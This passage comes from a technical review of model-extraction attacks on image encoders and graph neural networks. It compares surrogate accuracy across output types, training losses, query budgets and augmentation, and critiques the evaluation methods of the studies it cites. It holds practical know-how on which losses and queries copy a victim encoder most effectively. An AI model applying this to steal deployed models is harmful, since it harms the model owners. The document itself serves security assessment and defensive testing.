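They conclude that agreement can be used alongside accuracy to measure an attack's success. The line's points come only from one team's attacks on ResNet-18 victims, tested on ten-class tasks, and the team gives no measure of how widely the points scatter.

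The line can't hold for victims in general, either, because a surrogate that agrees with its victim on every image has exactly the victim's accuracy. One of the same team's victims scored 73.4% on STL-10, so a perfect copy would too, but the line predicts 94%. The correlation is probably strong because the attacks ranged from very bad to good. A bad surrogate gets many easy images wrong that the victim gets right, which lowers both its accuracy and its agreement with the victim. The correlation could be much weaker among good surrogates, which are the ones a tester most needs to rank.

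### How a surrogate can beat its victim

An exact copy has a ratio of 100%, so a ratio above that means the surrogate differs from the victim in some way that happens to help, and isn't evidence of a more complete extraction.

When Wu and colleagues used the RDA attack to copy an encoder trained on STL-10, a linear probe on the surrogate scored 70.67% on SVHN, which is 114% of the 61.85% scored by a probe on the victim. They suggest that the victim had overfitted its training images and so did worse on unfamiliar ones. If so, the surrogate should also have scored higher on traffic signs, which are about as unlike STL-10 as SVHN's house numbers are, but it scored 57.70% and the victim scored 64.45%.

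The team's other small victim, trained on CIFAR-10, scored 73.78% on SVHN, almost 12 points more than the STL-10 victim. Their surrogates, each trained on 2,500 Tiny ImageNet pictures, were only 3 points apart, at 73.74% and 70.67%. Much of the surrogates' SVHN score therefore seems to come from the query images and training method they shared.

On SVHN, the surrogates outperformed all three of the small victims that Liu and colleagues copied, with surrogate-to-victim ratios between 125% and 129%. Liu and colleagues suspect that SVHN resembles the ImageNet query images more than it resembles the victims' training data. That explanation is hard to accept for the victim trained on STL-10, whose surrogate had a ratio of 129%, because STL-10's images came from ImageNet.

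A better surrogate network is another possible cause, because these surrogates were ResNet-34s and the victims were ResNet-18s. The same authors also copied victims with several weaker designs into a ResNet-34, then tested both models on traffic signs. The ratio was highest for a VGG-19, an older type of network, trained on CIFAR-10. It scored 26.88% and its surrogate scored 41.69%, a ratio of 155%. When the victim was also a ResNet-34, the scores were almost equal, at 76.58% for the victim and 76.76% for the surrogate. But the choice of network can't explain the RDA result, because both of those models were ResNet-18s.

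### Scoring on images that the attacker queried

Dziedzic and colleagues report a surrogate that scored 92.1% on SVHN, against 80.5% for its victim. The attacker trained it with a supervised contrastive loss, which uses class labels to pull together the embeddings of images in the same class. The labelled query images came from SVHN's test set, and the paper doesn't describe leaving them out when scoring the surrogate, so the queried and scored images probably overlap.

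One can work out how much such an overlap could matter. SVHN's test set has 26,032 images. Suppose that the attacker queried 9,000 of them, the number the team used in its other comparisons of losses, and that the scoring covered the whole set. The surrogate would then have trained on 34.6% of the scored images. Even if it classified every one of those correctly, an overall score of 92.1% requires an accuracy of at least 87.9% on the rest:

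(0.921 − 0.346) / 0.654 = 0.879

The labels probably explain the result. Memorised answers alone would not, because 87.9% is still well above 80.5%. Training a network on 9,000 labelled house numbers is ordinary supervised learning, and it may produce a good house-number encoder with little help from the victim. The 92.1% therefore doesn't measure how much the surrogate learned from the victim's embeddings. To measure the victim's contribution, the team would have needed to train a second network with the same loss and labels but without those embeddings.

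In the same experiment, a surrogate trained with InfoNCE, which uses no labels, scored 86.2%. An overlap would affect this score differently, because a surrogate that perfectly matched the victim's embeddings of the queried images would score only about as well as the victim on them. The overlap could make a poor copy look closer to the victim than it is on new images, but it can't explain the excess over the victim's 80.5%, which may come from training on pictures of house numbers.

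The tester should split the images before the first query and score the surrogate only on images the attacker never sent to the victim. If the attacker had labels, the tester should also report how many there were and which task they were for.

### Controls

The most important control is an encoder trained on the same query images without the victim's answers. Liu and colleagues ran this control for one victim and one task, traffic signs. With 2,500 images, the victim's answers added about 8 percentage points. With 1,500 images, they added about 11, as the surrogate scored 77.73% and the control 66.42%. As one would expect, the victim contributes more when the attacker has fewer images.

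Even this control may overstate the victim's contribution. The researchers trained it with the same settings as the victim, which had 20 times as many images, and a method better suited to small datasets might have produced a stronger control. Neither they nor Wu and colleagues include such a control among their main results for SVHN, where it would help most to explain why the surrogates did better.

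An untrained encoder is the lowest useful baseline, because a network with random weights still maps different images to different vectors, and a probe trained on those vectors can often beat chance. A public pretrained encoder is also a useful baseline, even if the attacker trains the surrogate from scratch, because anyone can download one without querying the victim.

Two good classifiers agree on most easy images even when neither is a copy of the other, so a surrogate's agreement with the victim needs its own baseline. A suitable baseline is the victim's agreement with an encoder trained in the same way but from a different random seed. If that encoder agrees with the victim on 85% of images, a surrogate with 86% agreement is weak evidence of copying. Dziedzic and colleagues include an independently seeded encoder in one of their comparisons.

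Testers who compare two attacks also have to count queries in the same way. For Cont-Steal with 2,500 images, Wu and colleagues counted 250,000 queries, one per image in each of 100 epochs. Sha and colleagues estimated that Cont-Steal's queries cost $10, assuming $1 per 1,000 queries. That pays for 10,000 queries, so they seem to have counted each image once. Querying 10,000 images in each of 100 epochs would cost $1,000. Wu and colleagues compared RDA with StolenEncoder using the same number of queries for both, at totals of 2,500 and 25,000.

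Equal tuning is harder to arrange, because researchers know their own method best. Each attack should get the same number of trial settings, as well as the same surrogate network and query images, both of which affected Cong and colleagues' copies. To address the possible objection that RDA takes longer to train, Wu and colleagues gave the other attacks 300 epochs instead of 100. RDA still did better on CIFAR-10, the only task they checked.

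Repeating the attack with several random seeds shows how large a difference in accuracy must be to exceed random variation. A classifier that scores about 80% on the 12,630 test images of traffic signs has a standard error of about 0.36 points from the limited number of images alone. StolenEncoder and the version that queried every augmented view differed by 0.06 points, or 8 images. Variation between training runs adds to the sampling error and can be much larger. Most published figures have no error bars, although Wu and colleagues averaged one of their ablations over three runs.

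The tasks should include some that are far from the query images. Sha and colleagues illustrate Cont-Steal's advantage with an attack that uses STL-10 for both the queries and the test, which favors a surrogate that has learned little beyond that dataset. The tasks should also be hard enough to separate good encoders from bad ones. Wu and colleagues found that plain regression kept 96.16% of the victim's accuracy on handwritten digits and RDA kept 99.33%, but the gap between the two attacks was much larger on traffic signs.

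### Separating the victim's contribution: an example

The numbers in this example are invented. A tester copies an encoder using 5,000 photographs, then runs linear probes on two tasks whose images are unlike those photographs. Each trained encoder's score varies by about 2 points between seeds.

| Encoder (invented numbers) | Traffic signs | House numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 35% | 30% |
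| Same photographs, no victim | 62% | 68% |
| Surrogate | 74% | 70% |
| Victim | 80% | 60% |

Judged against the control, the attack succeeded better on traffic signs, even though the ratio is higher for house numbers (117%, compared with 93% for traffic signs). On traffic signs, training on the photographs alone raised accuracy from 35% to 62%, and the victim's answers added another 12 points, closing two-thirds of the 18-point gap between the control and the victim. On house numbers, the control was already more accurate than the victim, and the victim's answers added 2 points, which is no more than the variation between seeds.

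The tester could still check whether the surrogate had copied the victim's behaviour on house numbers by measuring how often the two agree. Suppose the surrogate agrees with the victim on 66% of the test images and the control agrees on 55%. Training on the victim's answers would then have changed which images the surrogate gets right, while barely changing how many. An attacker who wanted a better house-number reader would have gained almost nothing from the queries, but the 11 extra percentage points of agreement would help one preparing adversarial examples against the victim.

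## Embeddings compared with labels and logits: the measured difference

A fair comparison of outputs uses the same victim and query images and changes only what the service returns. In 2022, Dziedzic and colleagues ran a comparison close to this to test their idea that an encoder's long output makes it easier to copy than a classifier. The victim was their SimCLR encoder trained on CIFAR-10. For the label attack, they added a final layer that classified CIFAR-10 images and showed the attacker only the labels.

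| Encoder | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 79.0% | 67.9% | 65.1% |
| Surrogate trained on embeddings | 75.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
| Surrogate trained on labels, with a new linear probe | 66.9% | 56.0% | 38.1% |
| Surrogate trained on labels, with its own head | 65.6% | 52.4% | 32.1% |

The comparison with a new probe is fairer because both surrogates then have a linear layer trained on the task being tested. The embedding surrogate scored 8.6 points higher on both CIFAR-10 and STL-10, and 31.5 points higher on SVHN.

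This pattern is consistent with what a surrogate can learn from each output. CIFAR-10 and STL-10 share nine of their ten classes, so a surrogate that learns to tell trucks from deer for one has learned much of what it needs for the other. Reading the house numbers in SVHN depends on distinguishing the strokes and curves of digits, which a network doesn't need to do to predict CIFAR-10 labels. However, SVHN is the only one of the three tasks that is really new to the label surrogate, so the evidence about new tasks comes from a single pair of scores.

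### How far to trust the 31.5 points

The size of the gap depends on the loss the attacker uses to train on the embeddings. The embedding scores in the table match those of the surrogate trained with InfoNCE on 9,000 queries. A surrogate trained with MSE scored 58.8% on SVHN, which would reduce the gap to 20.7 points. A third loss, based on the Wasserstein distance between distributions, gave 63.9% on CIFAR-10 and 50.8% on STL-10, both lower than the scores of the surrogate trained on labels.

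The embedding surrogate beat the victim by 4.5 points on SVHN, so copying the victim more completely also can't explain all of its lead over the label surrogate. A perfect copy of the victim would have led the label surrogate by only 27.0 points.

A more serious problem is that the paper doesn't give the number of queries used to train the label surrogate, and the scores suggest that the two attacks weren't equally strong. Suppose the label attack used the same 9,000 images from CIFAR-10's 10,000-image test set. The victim labels about 79% of these images correctly, so a surrogate that had memorised its labels would score about 71% on the whole test set (0.9 × 79%), even if it got every other image wrong. The label surrogate scored 65.6% with its own head, so it either had different or fewer queries, or had not learned to reproduce the labels it trained on. A network of this size can usually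 memorise 9,000 labels, so longer training might have narrowed the gap.

The 32.1% on SVHN is also hard to explain. A surrogate of a CIFAR-10 classifier predicts classes such as "frog" or "truck", and matching those ten classes to the ten digits arbitrarily should give about 10% accuracy. The researchers must have taken a further step that the paper doesn't describe. They may have given the victim a separate head for each task, in which case the surrogate tested on SVHN was trained on digit labels. The 31.5-point difference would then measure how well a surrogate learns a known task from each type of output when the training images are unsuitable, and would be weak evidence about transfer to a new task.

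The table's caption mentions labels, posteriors and logits, but the text describes an attack on labels only, and there are no separate results for posteriors or logits. The experiment therefore compares embeddings only with hard labels and doesn't show that embeddings are better than logits.

### Changing the query images

Sha and colleagues attacked encoders trained with four self-supervised methods, used four sets of query images, and compared embeddings with both hard labels and probabilities. When the encoder and its classifier were both trained on CIFAR-10, embeddings gave better surrogates in every case.

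For the SimCLR victim, the size of the advantage from using embeddings depended on the queries. With CIFAR-10 images, which the victim had trained on, the surrogate's agreement with the victim was 0.785 from embeddings and 0.712 from hard labels. With SVHN images, agreement was 0.507 from embeddings and 0.192 from hard labels. With clothing images, agreement from hard labels was 0.182. These last two hard-label results are not far above the 0.1 expected from guessing among ten classes. With STL-10 images, surrogates reached an accuracy of 0.500 when trained on embeddings and 0.359 when trained on probabilities.

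These embedding surrogates were trained with MSE, and changing the loss raised accuracy more than changing the output type. With the same STL-10 queries, replacing probabilities with embeddings raised accuracy from 0.359 to 0.500, and then replacing MSE with InfoNCE raised it to 0.797. The benefit of embeddings therefore depends on the loss. Training on them with KL divergence, a common distillation loss, gave only 0.162, less than half the accuracy from probabilities.

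The embedding surrogate has one advantage in this comparison that does not come from the victim's output. Sha and colleagues trained its final linear layer on labelled images from the test task, but describe no such step for surrogates trained on labels or probabilities. When the queries were images of house numbers, the embedding surrogate's final layer therefore learned from correctly labelled photographs of animals and vehicles, while the label surrogate's final layer learned only from the labels the victim assigned to the house numbers.

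In the other study, a new probe raised the label surrogate's accuracy by between 1.3 and 6.0 points. The gain could well be larger for a surrogate whose original head was not trained on any images from the test task. Sha and colleagues' figures therefore reflect both the quality of the surrogate's encoder and the extra labels used to train its last layer. Only the encoder's quality bears on how much an embedding reveals.

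Sha and colleagues' label attack also looks weak next to later attacks. Its surrogate agreed with the victim on only 71.2% of images, despite learning from the victim's own training images. Zhu and colleagues' basic surrogate, trained on probabilities, had 91.56% accuracy on CIFAR-10 and its victim had 94.97%, so the two must have agreed on at least 86.5% of images. The results aren't directly comparable, because the victims differ and probabilities contain more information than labels. But they make it likely that a better label attack would have closed some of the gap, just as InfoNCE greatly improved on MSE.

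### Why unfamiliar queries hurt labels more

Agreement fell by 0.278 for embeddings and by 0.520 for hard labels when the query images changed from CIFAR-10 to SVHN. Sha and colleagues attribute the difference to the richer information in embeddings. This explains why embeddings do better in general, but not why the gap widened with the change of images.

One reason is that a classifier's labels become less varied on images outside its classes. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier labels 80% of images of house numbers "truck" and spreads the rest evenly over the other nine classes. Each label carries about 1.4 bits on average, less than half the maximum of 3.32. A surrogate could also match 80% of the labels by always predicting "truck", without learning what a truck looks like.

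The remaining information in the labels is mostly irrelevant to the victim's task. It shows where the boundary between "truck" and "ship" runs among pictures of house numbers. The boundary there could run in many other ways without changing the victim's answer for any photograph of a truck or a ship.

The embedding of a house number still has 512 entries. Some of them respond to edges, corners and colours that also occur in photographs of trucks, so a surrogate that learns to reproduce them learns features that are useful on other images. Entries that respond to fur or wheels may hardly vary across house numbers, which gives the surrogate little chance to learn them. This plausibly explains why embedding surrogates also got worse, though less than label surrogates did.

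In Dziedzic and colleagues' SVHN experiment, the embedding surrogate instead learned from images of the same kind as the victim's training data and was tested on an unfamiliar task. Both studies found a gap of 31.5 points for SVHN, but this is a coincidence. A tester should therefore vary the queries and the test tasks separately. Otherwise, a low score could mean either that the output contained too little information about the new task or that the queries didn't elicit that information.

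### Graph networks: a case where probabilities match embeddings

The clearest evidence that class outputs can be enough comes from models for graphs, which are sets of items (nodes) joined by links (edges). In a citation graph, for example, each node is a paper and each edge is a citation. A graph neural network computes an embedding for each node from the features of that node and its neighbours, and a final layer can turn the embedding into class scores.

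In *Model Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks*, Shen, He and colleagues (2021) compared three outputs that a graph service might return. Inductive networks can handle nodes they haven't seen in training. The outputs were an embedding of 64, 128 or 256 numbers; a list of three to eight class probabilities, depending on the graph; and a pair of coordinates from t-SNE, which places each embedding on a flat plot so that similar embeddings lie close together.

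The attack is the same for all three outputs. The surrogate learns to reproduce whichever vector the victim returned, using a loss based on the distance between that vector and the surrogate's own output. The attacker then freezes the surrogate and trains a small two-layer classifier on its output, using the true labels of the query nodes. Every surrogate's classifier therefore gets the same labelled data, unlike in Sha and colleagues' comparison.

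On Pubmed, a citation graph with three classes, the embedding surrogate had 87.7% accuracy and agreed with the victim on 90.6% of nodes. The surrogate trained on t-SNE coordinates had 82.3% accuracy and 84.6% agreement. These figures are probably too high. *Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2024) reports that the published code drew its test nodes from the whole graph, so the test included nodes from the victim's training set and the attacker's queries.

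Podhajski and colleagues repeated the comparison using separate nodes for training the victim (20%), the attacker's queries (30%) and testing (50%). The victim's accuracy on Pubmed was 84.4%, down from the 92.4% that Shen and colleagues had reported for the same type of network.

The repeat also introduced a contrastive loss, which improved most of the surrogates. The table gives accuracy with that loss, averaged over three surrogate designs. All the victims are Graph Isomorphism Networks.

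| Graph (number of classes) | Victim | Embeddings | Probabilities | t-SNE coordinates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pubmed (3) | 84.4% | 85.9% | 85.3% | 84.8% |
| ACM (3) | 89.0% | 86.0% | 89.3% | 78.1% |
| DBLP (4) | 77.2% | 76.6% | 77.7% | 73.6% |
| Coauthor (5) | 91.2% | 93.9% | 93.5% | 87.5% |
| Citeseer (6) | 83.4% | 81.7% | 82.0% | 71.6% |
| Amazon (8) | 81.9% | 90.4% | 88.4% | 59.3% |
| Average | 84.5% | 85.8% | 86.0% | 75.8% |

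Surrogates trained on probabilities and on embeddings performed almost equally well. Those trained on probabilities matched the victim's decisions slightly more often, with an average agreement of 88.0% compared with 86.0% for embeddings. This is expected because the probabilities come from the victim's own final layer, while an attacker with embeddings has to train a new classifier, whose decision boundaries may differ from the victim's.

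The t-SNE coordinates generally did worse as the number of classes grew. A classifier that receives only two numbers has to separate all the classes on a plane, which is easier for the three classes in Pubmed than for the eight in Amazon. ACM is an exception, because it has only three classes but the coordinates still did almost eight points worse than embeddings.

Which output trains the better surrogate on a given graph can depend on the loss. With Shen and colleagues' older loss, surrogates for the ACM graph averaged 82.1% when trained on embeddings and 73.6% when trained on probabilities. With the contrastive loss, those trained on probabilities scored more than three points higher than those trained on embeddings. A tester who had tried only the older loss would have concluded that returning probabilities was much safer for this graph.

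The equality was also measured only under narrow conditions. The surrogates and victims classified nodes into the same classes, so the experiment didn't test whether either surrogate could be reused for another task. The attacker received full probabilities, and surrogates trained on hard labels might have done worse. The attacker also had true labels for 30% of the nodes, more than the 20% on which the victim trained. This may be why the surrogates beat the victim by up to 8.5 points on Amazon, and an attacker with so many labels could have trained a decent model without any queries. But the labels can't fully explain the surrogates' accuracy, because the t-SNE surrogates had the same labels and averaged ten points less.

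### Copies made at both levels in 2026

More recent work still treats embeddings and labels as separate ways to extract a model. In *CITED*, Shen, Seraj and colleagues (2026) ran the same extraction attack on graph networks at what they call the embedding level and the label level. They wanted to help owners recognise a stolen model, whichever output the thief had used.

The method selects nodes near the victim's decision boundary, where the victim's outputs are most distinctive, and compares a suspect model's outputs with the victim's on those nodes. It compares embeddings by Wasserstein distance and labels by the share of nodes on which they match. A summary score then measures how well the comparison separates surrogates from independently trained models.

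On the CiteSeer graph, the score was 66.5 for embeddings and 59.3 for labels, while three older label-based methods scored between 15.3 and 20.5. The embedding and label scores come from different comparisons, so they can't be used to rank the two outputs, and neither measures how useful a surrogate is. The label result shows that a surrogate trained on labels alone can pick up enough of the victim's behaviour near its decision boundaries to reveal its origin. Labels therefore carry quite specific information about the victim's own task, even if they carry little about other tasks. This result applies to queries from the victim's training graph, a favourable setting for the attacker.

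### The missing comparison with full logits

None of these studies compares full logits with embeddings on a new task. Sha and colleagues used probabilities, which are nearly equivalent to logits if the service returns enough digits, but they tested the surrogates on the victim's own classes. The two graph comparisons also tested surrogates on the victim's own classes.

The linear algebra of the final layer suggests that the difference between training on embeddings and training on logits depends on the victim's number of classes. Ten logits leave out most of a 512-number embedding, but 1,000 logits can determine all of it. Even with 1,000 classes, a surrogate trained on logits makes errors, and recovering the embedding from its logits can greatly enlarge some of them, so it might still do worse than one trained directly on embeddings.

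To test this, one could give a single encoder heads with 10, 100 and 1,000 classes, then train a surrogate on each head's logits and one more on the embeddings, using the same images and equally well-tuned losses. One would then fit new probes to each surrogate for several tasks unlike any of the heads' classes. If the linear algebra holds in practice, the surrogates trained on logits should approach the embedding surrogate's performance as the number of classes rises past the length of the embedding. Until someone measures this, an assessor shouldn't assume that the large gaps found for hard labels apply to a service that returns a long list of precise scores.

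### When labels are enough

The case for labels is strongest when an attacker wants a model for one known task, has plenty of relevant images and can start from a good public encoder. The attacker then doesn't need most of the information in an embedding, and the public encoder already supplies general visual features.

The graph results support the part about a known task, at least for probabilities. For hard labels, the best support comes from *Caliber*, where labels worked as well as scores when the attacker had plenty of images from the victim's own source. In Sha and colleagues' results, however, labels trailed embeddings by 0.073 in agreement even with the victim's own training images. But their embedding surrogate had extra labels for its final layer, and their label attack was probably not strong. On balance, the evidence suggests that embeddings have at most a small advantage when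 the task is known and the queries are good.

An attacker who trains from scratch seems to need relevant images. Sha and colleagues' surrogate trained on labels copied the victim fairly well when the queries were CIFAR-10 images, but did barely better than guessing when they were images of clothing or house numbers.

A public encoder helps most when the victim's owner used a similar one. Even then, Raj and colleagues' hard-label surrogate agreed with its victim much less often on indoor scenes and Caltech-256 than on CIFAR-10. The first two tasks have many more classes, so the 5,000 labels included far fewer examples of each, and the attacker would need more queries for labels to be enough.

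Labels can reveal more than embeddings when the owner has added a private head to an unchanged public encoder, as in some of Zanella-Béguelin and colleagues' experiments. Labels depend on the private head, while the embeddings would reveal only which public encoder the service uses. If the owner retrains the encoder, the embeddings also contain private information.

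## Regression compared with contrastive training, by query budget and data

Neither regression nor contrastive training is always better for an attacker who receives embeddings. In the earliest comparison, regression did better with a few thousand queries, and contrastive training did better with tens of thousands. But that comparison used mean squared error as the regression loss, and later results suggest that much of contrastive training's lead comes from the weakness of that loss.

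### The comparison at 9,000 queries

Dziedzic and colleagues trained copies of their CIFAR-10 encoder with several losses, using the same 9,000 CIFAR-10 test images for each. The table gives linear-probe accuracy.

| Loss | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error (MSE) | 75.5% | 64.8% | 58.8% |
| Wasserstein distance | 63.9% | 50.8% | 49.5% |
| InfoNCE | 75.5% | 64.6% | 69.6% |
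| Soft nearest neighbour | 76.9% | 67.1% | 67.3% |
| Supervised contrastive (uses class labels) | 78.5% | 63.1% | 67.1% |
| Victim | 79.0% | 67.9% | 65.1% |

MSE and InfoNCE tied on CIFAR-10 and were 0.2 points apart on STL-10. The only clear difference was on house numbers, where InfoNCE scored 10.8 points higher than MSE and also scored higher than the victim.

The team also tried the loss from Barlow Twins, a self-supervised method, and reached only 26.9% on CIFAR-10. This loss is low when each entry of the surrogate's embedding correlates with the same entry of the victim's and with no other. An exact copy would meet that condition only if the victim's own entries were uncorrelated with each other, which may be why the loss failed.

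The tie between MSE and InfoNCE doesn't hold throughout the paper. In separate experiments on defences, the runs without any defence also used 9,000 queries from CIFAR-10's test set, but the MSE surrogate scored 66.3% on CIFAR-10 and the InfoNCE surrogate scored 52.2% and 53.1% in two runs. The victim was apparently a weaker encoder, since its own embeddings supported only about 67% accuracy. The InfoNCE attacker also sent two augmented views of each image. If each view counts as a query, that attacker had only 4,500 different images, half as many as the MSE attacker.

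### How the ranking changes with the budget

The clearest evidence about query budgets comes from an attack that queried the stronger CIFAR-10 encoder with images of house numbers. Each cell lists the MSE surrogate's accuracy, then the InfoNCE surrogate's.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 | STL-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 36.1 / 35.7 | 33.2 / 31.1 | 39.5 / 26.4 |
| 1,000 | 43.4 / 38.6 | 39.7 / 34.7 | 58.1 / 40.4 |
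| 5,000 | 55.6 / 50.5 | 47.6 / 46.6 | 58.7 / 72.7 |
| 10,000 | 59.3 / 59.3 | 50.0 / 51.6 | 58.0 / 73.1 |
| 20,000 | 58.1 / 69.3 | 50.9 / 56.6 | 56.6 / 72.8 |
| 50,000 | 61.6 / 71.8 | 52.7 / 57.6 | 59.3 / 67.1 |

On every task, MSE leads up to 1,000 queries and InfoNCE leads from 20,000. InfoNCE overtakes MSE between 1,000 and 5,000 queries for house numbers, between 5,000 and 10,000 for STL-10, and at about 10,000 for CIFAR-10. The soft nearest neighbour loss performs much like InfoNCE at the larger budgets, reaching 70.9% on CIFAR-10 and 60.3% on STL-10 after 50,000 queries.

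Dziedzic and colleagues conclude that MSE tends to be better when queries are limited and InfoNCE when there are more. The number of queries at which InfoNCE overtakes MSE varies, though. When they used 9,000 SVHN images to attack an encoder trained on SVHN, InfoNCE was already ahead on all three tasks, by 4.1 to 5.6 points.

MSE probably leads early because InfoNCE's pull towards the victim's embedding fades once the surrogate can tell the images in a batch apart. A network can soon learn to do that for 1,000 images, even if its embeddings are still some way from their targets. MSE keeps correcting all 512 entries until they match.

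This doesn't explain why MSE improved so little between 10,000 and 50,000 queries, gaining 2.3 points on CIFAR-10 while InfoNCE gained 12.5. More data should bring regression closer to the victim, so the training settings may be the cause. The team trained its surrogates with settings similar to those of the contrastively trained victims, and the paper describes no separate tuning for each loss, so the learning rate, for example, may suit InfoNCE better than MSE.

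The surrogate trained with InfoNCE scored 73.1% on house numbers with 10,000 queries but only 67.1% with 50,000, closer to the victim's 65.1%. The additional queries may have made the surrogate a closer copy of the victim, so that it lost some of the advantage it had gained from training on house numbers.

### Distance from the victim

The same team measured the distance between each surrogate's embeddings and the victim's on the victim's training images. For reference, they trained another encoder on the same data from a different random seed, without querying the victim.

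| Victim and queries | Independent encoder | MSE | InfoNCE | Soft nearest neighbour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 encoder, 9,000 CIFAR-10 images | 34.1 | 26.6 | 44 | 14.4 |
| CIFAR-10 encoder, 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 34.1 | 14.6 | 40 | 12.8 |
| ImageNet encoder, 50,000 CIFAR-10 images | 65.8 | 25.2 | 36.2 | 119.6 |

When the victim was the CIFAR-10 encoder, the InfoNCE surrogate was farther from it than an encoder that had not been trained on the victim's outputs. This agrees with the earlier derivation that minimising InfoNCE need not reproduce the victim's embeddings. But it tests that derivation only loosely, because InfoNCE ignores vector length, so a surrogate whose embeddings point in the right direction but are too long would also be far from the victim.

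MSE surrogates were always closer to the victim than the independent encoder was, as expected from a loss that minimizes this distance. An attacker who wants a drop-in replacement therefore has a reason to prefer regression, even when contrastive training gives better probe results. Surrogates trained with the soft nearest neighbour loss, which compares squared distances, were the closest to the CIFAR-10 encoder but the farthest from the ImageNet encoder, so the loss's behaviour is hard to predict across victims.

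### A larger victim

The ImageNet encoder is a ResNet-50 that returns 2,048 numbers. Dziedzic and colleagues attacked it with up to 250,000 queries, about a fifth as many as the images it had trained on. Each cell again gives MSE first and InfoNCE second.

| Queries | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | STL-10 | SVHN | Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 CIFAR-10 | 75.7 / 61.8 | 43.9 / 32.9 | 27.3 / 56.8 | 48.7 / 51.5 | 61.7 / 82.1 |
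| 50,000 ImageNet | 51.0 / 65.2 | 17.2 / 35.1 | 49.5 / 64.9 | 39.7 / 62.1 | 84.7 / 88.5 |
| 100,000 ImageNet | 55.5 / 68.1 | 23.0 / 38.9 | 27.1 / 63.1 | 27.3 / 61.5 | 82.1 / 89.0 |
| 200,000 ImageNet | 56.1 / 79.0 | 22.6 / 53.4 | 47.8 / 81.2 | 55.4 / 48.3 | 87.6 / 90.5 |
| 250,000 ImageNet | – / 80.0 | – / 57.0 | – / 85.8 | – / 71.5 | – / 90.2 |
| Victim | 90.3 | 71.5 | 94.9 | 79.4 | 91.9 |

With these ImageNet queries, InfoNCE did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons, often by more than 15 points. On CIFAR-100, it also kept improving as the query budget grew, while MSE stayed near 20%.

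The exception is the attack with 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. MSE led by 13.9 points on CIFAR-10 and 11.0 on CIFAR-100, which consists of similar tiny photographs, but trailed on every other dataset, including by 20.4 points on Fashion-MNIST. Testing only on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 would have given the wrong ranking of the losses for general use.

Some of these scores are too erratic to rank the two methods when their results are close. MSE scores on STL-10 are unstable, as noted earlier, and so are InfoNCE scores on house numbers, which fell from 61.5% to 48.3% when the budget doubled and then rose to 71.5% with another 50,000 queries. Without that drop, MSE would not have won any comparison that used ImageNet queries. The large gaps on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are more convincing because they appear at all three budgets.

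How closely a surrogate appears to match the victim also depends on the task. The best surrogate scored 1.4 points below the victim on Fashion-MNIST and 14.5 points below it on CIFAR-100. Fashion-MNIST is a weak test here, because an InfoNCE surrogate with 50,000 queries already scored 88.5% on it but only 35.1% on CIFAR-100.

### Negatives, or a better distance?

Besides using negatives, InfoNCE differs from MSE in measuring cosine similarity, so it ignores the scale of the embeddings, which can slow training with MSE. Regression with cosine distance is therefore a fairer comparison for InfoNCE, and Wu and colleagues included it when they tested different losses against their CIFAR-10 encoder. They trained all the surrogates on the same 2,500 Tiny ImageNet images, with the same averaged targets and augmentation.

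| Loss | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Traffic signs | Average of seven tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSE | 65.7% | 31.0% | 32.8% | 61.0% |
| Cosine distance | 80.2% | 43.8% | 55.5% | 72.5% |
| InfoNCE | 74.0% | 39.2% | 58.8% | 69.4% |

InfoNCE beat MSE on all seven tasks, yet lost to cosine distance on six of them. Changing the distance in a regression loss raised the average by 11.5 points, and adding negatives to cosine distance lowered it by 3.1. If the same held in the 2022 experiments, much of InfoNCE's lead there would disappear against a cosine regression loss, which the team didn't include in those comparisons. (The closest thing they tried was the SimSiam method, which uses cosine similarity without negatives but adds a small prediction network. Against the SVHN encoder, it did worse than MSE.)

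The result is limited evidence against contrastive training because it comes from only 2,500 distinct pictures, a range where regression should do relatively well. None of these studies reports cosine regression with 50,000 or more pictures. Cosine also isn't reliably the best choice for regression, since Liu and colleagues got better results with Euclidean distance.

Results can differ even more between papers that use the same or similar losses. KL divergence, which treats embeddings as if they were class scores, averaged 70.6% in Wu and colleagues' comparison and reached 57.0% on traffic signs. Liu and colleagues got 9.5% on traffic signs from a similar distillation loss, and Sha and colleagues got 20.3% on CIFAR-10 from KL divergence, even with CIFAR-10 queries. The temperature or the scale of the embeddings could explain the difference, but the papers don't show which.

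### What augmentation contributes

Sha and colleagues compared four attacks on a SimCLR encoder and a classifier, both trained on CIFAR-10. Their results seem at first to separate the effects of augmentation and negatives.

| Attack | CIFAR-10 queries | STL-10 queries | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain regression (MSE) | 0.790 | 0.500 | 0.290 |
| StolenEncoder (regression with augmentation) | 0.808 | 0.767 | 0.041 |
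| InfoNCE | 0.828 | 0.797 | 0.031 |
| Cont-Steal | 0.854 | 0.828 | 0.026 |

With STL-10 queries, Cont-Steal was 0.328 more accurate than plain regression. StolenEncoder, which uses no negatives, achieved 0.267 of that gain, or about four-fifths. This suggests that augmentation accounts for most of the gain and contrastive training adds a modest improvement.

This reading assumes that each row keeps what the row above it added. But Sha and colleagues list augmentation among the differences between Cont-Steal and the earlier InfoNCE attack, which implies that their InfoNCE surrogate had none. If so, negatives without augmentation closed 0.297 of the gap, and augmentation without negatives closed 0.267. Either change alone would then be nearly enough, and using both would add only a few points.

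Neither StolenEncoder nor InfoNCE uses MSE, so an unsuitable learning rate for MSE could explain part of the improvement in both rows.

Two other experiments show that augmentation and the choice of distance separately affect accuracy. Liu and colleagues used Euclidean distance throughout and found that augmentation raised accuracy on traffic signs by 27.7 points with 2,500 images and by 33.3 points with 1,500. Wu and colleagues found that, with the same augmentation, MSE scored 11.5 points lower than cosine distance. None of these papers reports all four surrogates needed to measure what negatives add: cosine regression and InfoNCE, each trained on the same images with and without augmentation.

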